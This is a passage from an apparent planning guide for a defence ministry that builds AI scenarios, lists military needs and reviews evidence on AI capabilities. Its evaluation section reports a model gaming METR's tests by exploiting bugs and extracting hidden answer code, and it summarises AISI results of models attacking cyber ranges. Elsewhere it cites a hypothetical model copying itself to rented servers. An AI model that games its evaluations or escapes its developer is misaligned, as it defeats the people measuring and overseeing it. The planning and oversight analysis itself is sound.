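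Choosing the most severe scenarios exposes dangers that officials would prefer not to think about, but precautions look good in all of them. Unless the set also includes a scenario in which the danger never arrives, the ministry won't see what it would give up by preparing.

Choosing for variety means keeping scenarios that are as different as possible. The set may include a scenario that few people believe in, which the planners will have to defend to a sceptical minister. This is still the best of the three rules for dividing a budget, provided that the scenarios differ in what they would require the ministry to do. The set can include both severe and dull scenarios.

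### Three real sets

GO-Science chose its scenarios for variety. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, chose theirs mainly for severity. Their paper reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the Canadian prime minister and cabinet. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), instead covered the full range of a single axis. In the table, ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities.

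| | United Kingdom | Canada | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axes | Capability, distribution, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation | Gain in capabilities (5 values), controllability (2), number of leading developers (3) | Pace of progress |
| Participants | 13 government bodies, with outside experts as advisers and reviewers | About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives | OECD staff, outside experts and nine national delegations |
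| Scenarios for 2030 | Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy, Take-Off | AI Stall, Precarious Precipice, Hypercompetition, Hyperpower, Rogue ASI | Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates |
| Known use | Departments test policies against them | Workshop discussion and recommendations to governments | Contribution to an international report on AI safety |

The British scenarios show why it is useful to have several axes. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 out of 5 for capability, so a planner who looked only at that axis would treat them as the same world. But security scores 4 in Slow Burn, where defenders generally keep up with attackers, and only 2 in Open Frontier, because systems that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best and attackers have pulled ahead.

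The set also shows how quickly scenarios become outdated. GO-Science developed its earlier set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, in 2023 but published it only in April 2025. By 2026 it had renamed "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint outright. It had also merged two overlapping scenarios and added "Augmented Growth", in which AI makes workers more productive without replacing most of them, to balance the risks with some opportunities.

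GO-Science says British departments have used the scenarios widely, and it gives a worked example from the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials there kept only the three scenarios with highly capable AI, because they thought the important question for the health service was how Britain would use such systems, not whether they would exist. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to test and refine the scenarios. Dropping the other two scenarios was risky because they were the most likely to reveal that a hospital plan that works in the remaining three could still fail if AI turned out to need constant supervision.

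Cass-Beggs and da Mota picked five of 30 possible combinations (5 × 2 × 3), concentrating on fast progress because they thought governments neglected it. Three of the five involve superintelligence by 2030. They considered it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence that soon, but they included scenarios in which people do because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. An implausible scenario is worth including if it tests an assumption in somebody's plan.

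They sorted the resulting policies into "no regrets" actions, such as hardening computer systems against attack, which are useful in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. But they suggest that governments may need to do both as soon as possible, because the stakes are so high and the costs "relatively modest". A ministry with a fixed budget can't do that. Some of the bets also conflict. Those for AI Stall include promoting rapid adoption, while those for Precarious Precipice include international limits on overall adoption if necessary. Scenarios are meant to help a government choose between such policies.

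The OECD set is the easiest to explain to a minister. Hobbs and colleagues describe AI in each of the four scenarios using nine indicators, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation. They add two variants of each scenario, including a "Forgetful AI" that is capable but poor at learning as it goes. They assign no probabilities and found too little evidence to rule out any scenario. But because the set has only one axis, it cannot distinguish between a world in which three firms own the best systems and one in which every army has them.

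The OECD says in a note beside its *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* that the scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. Hobbs and colleagues had also received advice from that report's writers, so finding the same futures in the scenarios and the safety report is not independent confirmation.

Slow progress also means different things in the three sets. In the OECD's slowest scenario, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in late 2025. In Canada's, it is only slightly better than in 2026. In GO-Science's slowest scenarios, it is still substantially more capable than in 2026. AI systems in the OECD's slowest scenario handle tasks that take people hours. METR's estimate for March 2026 is already at least 16 hours, which reaches into the "hours or days" of the OECD's next scenario up. The comparison is loose because METR's figure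 is for a 50% success rate. Progress could still stall, but probably not at the level in the OECD's slowest scenario.

### How sets go wrong

The Pentagon has been writing scenarios for over a century, and its record is not encouraging. Michael Fitzsimmons's *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon*, published by the U.S. Army War College in 2019, reports that before 2002 each armed service generally used its own scenarios, threat assessments and data to develop and justify its requirements. An air force that writes its own scenarios, for example, is unlikely to conclude that it needs fewer aircraft. Requirements across the department also rested mostly on a single pair of war scenarios, one in Iraq and one in North Korea.

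In 2002 the Pentagon set up a central process to produce a wider range of scenarios, which senior leaders would approve and everyone would share. Fitzsimmons found that this helped people developing particular programmes, because they needed detailed data with official backing. It helped much less with strategy, because a large approved data set is of little use to senior officials while they argue, bargain and change their minds. He notes that the defence secretaries Donald Rumsfeld, Robert Gates and Leon Panetta never mention the process in their memoirs. This is weak evidence on its own, since memoirs leave out most staff work, but Fitzsimmons had also taken part in the process and interviewed more than a dozen officials who knew it.

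He recommends separating the scenarios for strategy from those for programmes, and spending less effort on data and more on analysis. A smaller ministry can follow the same advice by keeping each scenario to a page or two and having the minister argue about the drafts. It should also not let any branch write a scenario alone if that branch stands to gain from it.

A set of scenarios can also focus too heavily on the last disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios to guide preparations for emergencies, and 12 of them were about terrorism. The other three were a pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. The weapons in the 12 varied, from anthrax to a nuclear bomb, but the cause was always a deliberate attack. A defence ministry that has just suffered a ransomware attack could easily write 12 scenarios about cyberattacks and none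 about a supplier going bankrupt. Counting the scenarios by cause takes a few minutes and would expose the problem.

Some sets of scenarios differ mainly in how optimistic they are. Suppose that AI makes the country rich in "Golden Age" and ruins it in "Dark Age", but the armed forces need the same fallbacks for the same software in both. For the ministry's planning, these are the same scenario. To catch this, planners can list what they would most want to have bought by 2030 in each scenario, without looking at the titles. If two lists match, the planners can drop one of those scenarios.

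Participants' feelings about who controls the AI can also distort how they assess a scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that participants in the Ottawa workshop debated at length the benefits of a single superintelligence under American control. When China controlled it instead, some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen" and the group identified no benefits. The two scenarios would differ for Canada, which is an American ally, but a group that can't think of one benefit, even a new medicine, is probably reacting to the owner rather than working through the consequences.

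### Whether scenarios change anyone's judgement

Consultants tell many success stories about scenarios, but controlled experiments are much rarer. Most of these experiments measure what people think just after the exercise, not how their decisions turn out years later.

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which scenarios led business students to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This is usually an improvement, since most people's ranges are too narrow. Schoemaker argued that scenarios counteract overconfidence by using another bias, the tendency to find detailed stories convincing. This effect can go too far, as it did with Tetlock's experts, whose probabilities ended up adding to more than 100%.

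*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, published in 2015 by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, reports field experiments in which transport specialists judged long-term investments. Working with several scenarios made the specialists neither more nor less confident overall. A single scenario raised or lowered their opinion of an investment, depending on how the investment fared in that scenario. The specialists also came to favour more flexible investments.

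Both results should worry the ministry a little. If one story can change an expert's opinion, whoever chooses which scenario the minister reads first can influence the decision, so the minister should see all of them together. And if working with scenarios makes people prefer flexibility, it will tend to steer them towards option C, the staged mix with a reserve, whether or not C is the best choice. None of this shows that officials who use scenarios make better decisions. The reason to use them is mainly that planning for a single future is a weak alternative.

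### The ministry's four scenarios

The ministry's two axes, the pace of progress and the spread of advanced AI, are similar to those in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. Its five scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. CFG admits that it did not define these dimensions precisely. The ministry has to define its axes precisely, or its staff will argue later about which scenario they are in.

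The planners start from a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. If progress "slows", the horizon doubles only three times by December 2030, reaching 128 hours, about three weeks of one person's work. If it "continues", the horizon doubles every seven months and reaches about 4,500 hours, more than two years' work. Advanced AI stays with "a few" if three firms control all the leading systems and customers can use them only through those firms' data centres. It "spreads" if anyone can download a system about as good as the best and run it on equipment that a small state or a well-funded gang could buy.

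| | A few firms control advanced AI | Advanced AI spreads widely |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Narrow Club | Common Tools |
| Progress continues | Gatekeepers | Open Field |

None of the four combinations is impossible, so the planners keep them all and write each one with dates, actors and events.

In *Narrow Club*, new data centres wait years for electricity, and AI progress slows from 2027. AI shares fall sharply in 2028, and the three firms that survive raise their prices. In 2029 the ministry's supplier withdraws the model version that runs its supply software and offers a replacement at three times the cost. The rival state cannot buy from any of the three firms and has fallen behind. The ministry has good tools but can barely afford to keep them.

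In *Common Tools*, progress slows in the same year, but free systems catch up with the paid ones by 2028. Criminals and every army in the region have much the same software. In February 2029, a gang with no state support locks the navy's fuel-ordering system for nine days, using AI only slightly better than what the leading firms sold in 2027.

In *Gatekeepers*, AI systems do most AI research by 2029, but a shortage of chips keeps progress at its earlier pace. Two American firms and one in the rival state have the leading systems. In June 2028, during a trade dispute, the US government restricts foreign access to the American systems. From then on, the ministry gets each new version six months late, while the rival's armed forces get their own country's new versions immediately.

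In *Open Field*, progress also continues, but in 2028 thieves copy and publish the weights of a leading system (the numbers set in training, which let others run it). The ministry can now use a system as good as anyone's without asking a supplier, and so can the rival and the groups it sponsors. In October 2029 attackers find faults in the software of the country's main port faster than its staff can repair them, and the port closes for two weeks.

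The planners then try the shopping-list test and find that the lists overlap, but no two match. In Narrow Club they would most want a contract with a fixed price and the right to change supplier. In Common Tools they would want basic security in every unit, however small. In Gatekeepers they would want forces that can work without foreign AI, and in Open Field they would want computers and staff to run the ministry's own copy and repair faults quickly.

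Finally, the planners give the scenarios to people who had no part in writing them: a supply officer, an AI engineer, a finance ministry official and a retired general who plays the rival. In the first draft, nothing bad happened in either of the scenarios where AI progressed slowly. The supply officer pointed out that the planners had confused slow progress with safety, so they added the navy's nine days without fuel orders.

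The engineer's more serious objection is that progress doesn't accelerate in any of the four scenarios, whereas the British, Canadian and OECD sets all include one in which it does. Adding a third value to the pace axis would make six scenarios, and the staff have time for only four. The planners decide to treat acceleration as a shock, a sudden event that GO-Science recommends testing a plan against separately. They will apply it to whichever budget holds up in the four scenarios. The engineer is not satisfied, and asks them to record that if AI progress does accelerate before 2030, the ministry will have given that scenario less thought than any of the others.

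## Needs assessment: what the state must be able to do

The ministry's planners have four scenarios but can't yet connect them to the budget. They begin to do so in the needs assessment, the first of the four stages, by listing what the armed forces would have to do in each scenario. One such need is to order fuel for the fleet when the ordering system is down. The ministry could meet this need with a second ordering system from another firm or with a binder of telephone numbers.

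Separating needs from products is especially useful with AI because the products change so fast. A model that the ministry chooses in 2027 may be gone by 2029, as happens in Narrow Club, but ships will still need fuel. Paul Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (RAND, 2002) compares defence planning to designing a house whose owners want plenty of electrical sockets, although they don't know what they will plug into them.

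Planners can also agree on needs when they disagree about probabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an unreleased AI model copies itself from its developer's computers to rented cloud servers. Without estimating how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power that agency would have to make the cloud company shut down the servers.

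### From a scenario to a list of needs

The planners go through a scenario's events in order and ask what the ministry would have to do at each point. In Common Tools, a gang locks the navy's fuel-ordering system for nine days. On the first day, someone has to notice the attack, disconnect the system before the gang reaches another one, and get fuel to ships already running low. Over the following days, staff have to order fuel by other means and rebuild the records.

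They write each answer as an action on an object, such as "disconnect a compromised network" or "deliver fuel to ships". This exposes vague entries. The ministry can run an exercise to test whether staff can disconnect a network, but nobody can say whether it has "cyber resilience", because the phrase names no action.

Each need also requires a minimum standard. *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (Abbass, Bender and colleagues, 2009) shows how to set one, using the example of how many vehicles an army should buy. It turns each scenario into a list of tasks, then gives each task a quantity, earliest start, maximum delay and duration. In the same way, "deliver fuel to ships" might become "deliver 200 tonnes a day, starting within 12 hours, for nine days".

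Numerical requirements should come from the mission. Davis takes the example of halting an invasion within 100 km of the border. An army that meets little resistance can advance 40 to 100 km a day, so the defenders have one to two and a half days. A headquarters that needs a week to set up its communications would therefore fail, however good its equipment.

The next step is to merge duplicates. "Order fuel by telephone" and "issue spare parts from paper records" may come from different scenarios, but one entry can cover both because the same staff could do them with the same training. "Defend the networks" would be too broad an entry, because a ministry could be quick at disconnecting a network but very poor at repairing it.

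Finally, for each need, the planners record which scenarios it arises in and how much of it each scenario requires. They should not average these amounts. Suppose the army needs 10 fuel trucks in three scenarios and 90 in the fourth. The average is 30, which is three times what the army needs in the first three scenarios and a third of what it needs in the fourth. Abbass and colleagues advise against averaging because each result belongs to a different possible future. They also advise against simply taking the worst case, which can overstate the resources a force requires.

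### Needs that come from opportunities

Most needs on such a list come from things going wrong. But AI might also help the armed forces do ordinary work better. Planners who studied only disasters would miss this and drift towards option B, hardening.

*Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), provides a useful checklist of 18 military tasks that come before anyone selects or attacks a target. The tasks fall into four areas: command and control, information management, logistics and training. For each task, the paper lists what AI could already do and what experts thought "fairly certain" or "likely" by about 2035. The benefits they saw included faster analysis of large amounts of data, more alternative plans for a commander to choose from, and less staff time spent on routine work.

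The ministry's planners ask, for each task on the list, whether doing it better would change the outcome of any scenario. Better operational planning would change the outcome in Gatekeepers and Open Field, where the rival could use AI to change its own plans quickly. Better training simulators might save money but wouldn't change the outcome of any of the four scenarios, so the planners leave them to the ordinary training budget.

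They rely much less on what the experts thought AI could do. Grand-Clément mapped what was technically feasible, not what armed forces had adopted. She concluded that experts did not expect ground-breaking advances in these tasks in the near future, but her last interviews were in September 2023. Even at the slower of the two growth rates, time horizons would have doubled four times between then and March 2026. Her account of the tasks is far less dated, because armies still have to move fuel and plan operations.

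An opportunity can create a second need. One drawback Grand-Clément lists is that military staff may lose skills. If AI plans the deliveries every day, the clerks who used to plan them will forget how, and the ministry will depend more on a manual fallback while its staff become less able to provide one. Abbass and colleagues give a more dangerous example, in which a state that acquires the means to strike first provokes the threat it wanted to defeat.

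### How the Pentagon sets its requirements

This approach is called capabilities-based planning. Davis defines it as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within "an economic framework that necessitates choice". A ministry has to rank its needs because it doesn't have enough money to prepare for everything. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) quoted this definition. Davis himself called the idea "nothing new", and was building on a Pentagon review from 2001.

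For nearly four decades before that, American planners had designed their forces around one or two very demanding scenarios, assuming that forces able to cope with those could cope with anything else. Davis calls this "a trick" that worked as long as the Soviet Union threatened the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the Pentagon substituted Iraq and North Korea and assumed that both were stronger than seemed likely.

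Davis thinks it is a mistake to contrast capabilities-based planning with planning against threats, as many people do. The National Academies agreed with him that the main fault of the old method was its reliance on single, detailed scenarios. Such a scenario can be demanding in one respect and far too easy in another. For example, planners might assume that the enemy has an enormous army but would give weeks of warning.

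Davis suggests listing many scenarios by name and then asking which operations they have in common. In his example, 15 scenarios reduce to seven operations, such as destroying mobile missile launchers immediately. He left out anything the services would do without being told. He writes that it would be silly for the defense secretary to spend time urging the air force to control the air.

The Pentagon's main process for approving requirements, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), was much less selective. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on running it, *CJCSI 3170.01H* (2012), grouped similar capabilities so that boards could review them as a set. Writing in Breaking Defense (2025), a critic who had co-written a study of JCIDS complained that it "divorced needs from resources". Officials approved long documents about what the forces needed, with little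 connection to the money.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of JCIDS in a memo of 20 August 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. A copy dated 7 November, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), sets out what replaces it. (The administration now calls the Pentagon the Department of War.)

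Under the new system, each service approves its own requirements. The council of senior officers that used to approve them instead ranks the armed forces' "Key Operational Problems" every year. A new board takes the top problems from that list and recommends how to spend money that the department sets aside in each budget, starting with 2027. Another new body runs experiments with industry to find solutions. Most of these changes were due within 120 days, or by early March 2026 if the period began with the November copy. The memo is firm evidence that the leaders ordered the change, but it can't show how well the new boards work.

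The ranked list of problems is close to what Davis recommended, and the reserve addresses the complaint about money. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair both the new board and the Section 1535 committee, so they could fund a need that the committee finds. However, the services may again write requirements to suit themselves, as Fitzsimmons found they did before 2002. A small ministry can copy the ranked list and the reserve without leaving the other requirements to its army, navy and air force.

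### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues, a team of five in a research taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, tried the method on AI in a pilot in the summer of 2026. They studied four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power through AI, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks.

The team gave each class three axes with two values each. For cyberattacks, the axes were whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts alone or a human approves the decisive step. They wrote one scenario for each combination, which made eight in each class and 32 in all. If more than one scenario fitted a combination, they chose the most severe.

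The team wrote each government capability as a function and a target, which produced 65 capabilities. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means cutting off AI systems that are already in use. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and gives two scores.

| Criterion | What the rater decides | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes or no |
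| Deployable | Could a generally competent government do it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Externalities | How much harm would the action itself do? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe) |

A government chooses a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it. The team does not add the scores together because a total can hide extremes. Shutting down every large data centre in a country, for example, might stop a crisis but also wreck hospitals and banks, and a middling total would hide both the benefit and the harm.

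| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It applies, its effectiveness is at least 2 and its harm is at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | Its effectiveness is 3 and its harm is at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | Its effectiveness is at least 2 and its harm is 1 |
| Load-bearing | It is necessary and its effectiveness is at least 2 |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

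"No-regret" here only means useful without serious side effects, which is looser than the sense of regret that planners use to compare options.

Coordination ranked highest under most of the rules. The two leading capabilities were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking the government's contacts with AI developers, suppliers and allies.

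Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use counted in 32%, the highest share. Coordination seems to help somewhat in most crises but rarely to end one. The agreement among the other four rules is also weaker evidence than it appears, because all four require an effectiveness of at least 2, and any capability that satisfies do-no-harm also satisfies no-regret.

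The most worrying result is that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities that Mengesha and colleagues rated, all at once, while the biological scenarios required few. They infer that a state with only some of these capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". The count of 12 partly reflects their definition, which also treats a capability as required if other measures that depend on it would fail without it. But if they are right, a ministry that buys one capability a year may see little benefit until it has nearly all of them.

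They also estimated the gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where governments already have hospitals, laboratories and security teams.

All of these results rest on very little data. The researchers did the rating themselves and also tried using language models as raters. They covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice. They give the full matrix as 65 capabilities by 28 scenarios, although the design implies 32 scenarios and a comparison with GO-Science's scenarios covers 29. The ranking probably uses 28, because the shares of 4% and 32% match one and nine scenarios out of 28. A complete matrix of that size has 1,820 cells with five judgements in each, so one rater would have to make 9,100 judgements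 to fill it.

The scenarios are also weighted towards fast progress. Most of them could not happen in GO-Science's Slow Burn, so a ministry that took its whole list from the pilot would be poorly prepared for Narrow Club. The pilot also covers only what a government would need in a crisis. The raters assumed a generally competent state, so planners need the capabilities assessment to find out what a real one can do. The ministry's planners borrow the pilot's format and yes-or-no questions but ignore its ranking.

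### Where lists of needs go wrong

The most common error is to name a product as a need. An army branch that wants a particular AI tool will readily list "an AI tool for forecasting fuel use" as a need, then find that only one firm sells it. Planners can catch this error by asking whether two very different purchases could meet the need. "More aircraft" fails this test, but Davis's example, "suppress or avoid enemy air defences", passes because a force could do it with stealth aircraft, long-range missiles or attacks on radar stations.

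Lists also grow too long to rank. Comparing every pair in a list of 65 needs would take 2,080 comparisons, while a list of 12 would take 66. Officials given the longer list will probably call everything a priority, so the budget will go to whoever argues hardest.

A list can also depend too heavily on one vivid scenario. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the planners had not allowed for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues say this omission made the response to Covid-19 ineffective. American officials derived a national list of emergency capabilities from the National Planning Scenarios, which were biased towards terrorism, and the list had the same bias. If planners record which scenarios each need comes from, they can see which needs depend on only one. They may still keep such a need if failing to meet it would be ruinous.

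### The ministry's four needs

The planners work through their four scenarios and the UNIDIR tasks and list 31 needs, which they cut to 12 by merging duplicates. They then drop five that the armed forces would meet anyway, such as guarding depots, and three that arise in only one scenario and where failure by the ministry would do limited damage.

Some entries need rewriting first because they describe a purchase rather than a need. In Narrow Club, the planners had most wanted a contract with a fixed price and the right to change supplier. The underlying need is to keep supplying the troops after a firm withdraws its software. The same need arises in the other three scenarios. In Common Tools, the fuel-ordering system fails. In Gatekeepers, the American government could turn a six-month delay into a complete cut-off. In Open Field, faults in the port's software stop deliveries for two weeks.

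| Need | Minimum standard | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supply units when the usual software is unavailable | Start within 12 hours, deliver 60% of normal fuel, food and ammunition, and continue for 30 days | All four scenarios |
| 2. Cut off a compromised network while orders still reach the troops | Cut it off within one hour, and keep orders moving for 14 days | Common Tools, Gatekeepers, Open Field |
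| 3. Repair dangerous faults in essential software before attackers use them | Repair each fault within 72 hours of finding it | Common Tools, Gatekeepers, Open Field |
| 4. Redirect a brigade when the enemy changes its plan | Issue a workable new plan within six hours | Gatekeepers, Open Field |

The standards are judgements, and the planners record the reason for each. They chose 30 days for the first need because the supply officer expects a replacement system to take that long to install. For the fourth, the retired general who plays the rival thinks he could redirect an attack in 12 hours. The brigade needs six of those hours to start moving, which leaves six for the new plan. The AI engineer doubts the 72 hours in the third need, because in Open Field attackers might find and use a fault within a day. The others keep the figure for now but write her objection beside it.

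Davis treats requirements as decisions that leaders make, because intelligence about an enemy cannot settle how much risk to accept. The planners therefore ask the minister to approve the four standards in person. The finance ministry official insists on two more columns, one for the person responsible for each need and one for its cost. The planners leave the cost column empty until they know what the ministry can already do.

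The minister is surprised that a study of AI has produced a list of needs that never mentions AI. The first three needs come from threats that AI could make worse, and the fourth from a task that AI might do better. But the ministry could also meet the fourth by hiring more staff officers, or by stationing the brigade closer to the border so it needs less time to move.

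## Capabilities assessment: what AI systems, rivals and one's own institutions can do

The ministry's planners have listed four things the armed forces must be able to do, with a minimum standard for each. In the capabilities assessment, they find out which standards the ministry would fail to meet. They have to study AI systems, which could help an attacker or the ministry, then the rival's armed forces, and finally the ministry's own staff, equipment and procedures.

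In all three cases, it helps to separate three levels of capability. A capability is *demonstrated* if someone has shown it in a test, *fielded* if the units that need it have it, and *effectively used* if those units can do the job with it under realistic conditions. For example, a developer might demonstrate a model that drafts supply plans. The army fields the model by installing it in every depot, but uses it effectively only if the clerks can get fuel to the right place when things go wrong. A war would test effective use, but most published evidence about AI concerns demonstrated capability.

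### What tests of AI measure

Researchers mainly use four kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves | Whether the problems resemble the user's own |
| Time horizon | The difficulty of the tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate | Most work outside software, and very high reliability |
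| Simulated attack | How far a system gets in breaking into an imitation network | Defenders who notice and respond |
| Trial with human users | The difference that AI makes to what people achieve | Models released since the trial began |

Irregular, a company that tests whether AI models can attack computer systems, recently reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The challenges use real systems, so a planner can reasonably conclude that the newer model is much better at attacking computers. But a planner can't tell from the score whether Astra could break into the ministry's network, because nobody knows whether that network is more like the challenges Astra solved or the ones it didn't.

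### Time horizons and their ceiling

To measure a time horizon, METR first hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on its tasks. It then runs an AI system six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to the results. A simple form of such a curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a skilled human needs for the task, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which its chance of success is one half), and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

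The ministry will usually want better odds than that. Suppose that *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 1, a value chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. The system would then succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

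In METR's series, the time horizon rises from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a month later. METR has revised some of its figures since first publishing them. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the original set of tasks and 214 minutes on a larger set. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A planner should therefore compare models only within one version of the series.

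The hours measure how hard a task is, not how long an AI system takes to do it. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, so a horizon of 16 hours is closer to two days' work by a new employee than by an experienced one. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. AI systems do worse on messier work, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy. The ministry can use the series to judge how well AI might find faults in the port's software, but it is a much weaker guide to how well AI might redirect a brigade.

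Besides the 16-hour ceiling on its reliable measurements, METR had another difficulty when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden methods, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, and detected more of it than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The result depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts (METR, 2026).

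| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval runs from less than two days of work to more than five years. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

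Of the three treatments, METR's usual rule comes closest to measuring whether the system will do the job as instructed, which is what a buyer wants to know. A planner worried about attackers might prefer to count cheating as success, because attackers also break rules. But a model that finds the answer key to a long task hasn't shown that it could do the task, so the 270 hours probably exaggerate what an attacker could achieve too. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* that the 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos.

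METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which is sensible but a little circular, because planners use METR's measurements to learn whether the trend still holds. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

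The lack of a measurement doesn't show that a model is weak. METR's list, as updated in May 2026, had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and METR warns that the list isn't a complete record of the most capable systems.

### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds imitation company networks called cyber ranges and has AI models attack them. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no defenders, and the model starts with some access to it.

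AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. According to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten.

Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the rise from three successes to six reflects a doubling of ability. If both versions were equally capable, the nine successes would split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. The evidence for progress in general is stronger, since GPT-5.5 also completed the first range three times and no model had completed either range before April.

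By December these ranges were out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a range with much stronger security and no planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months building the range and said that a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

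A typical attack was also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's report that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours presumably refers to a faster run.

Some features of the test made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and nobody was watching the network. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI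 can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He said they also give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Other features of the tests suggest that they understate what the models can do. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better setup, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Haigh added that the imitation network may be more secure than many real ones. A ministry with 20-year-old logistics software should consider whether its own network is among the less secure.

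The running time matters to the ministry as much as the success rate. An attack that began at 6 p.m. and lasted 15.4 hours would finish at about 9.25 the next morning. A security team that watches the network all night would have many chances to notice it, but a team that comes in at eight would have less than an hour and a half before it finished.

### Trials with people

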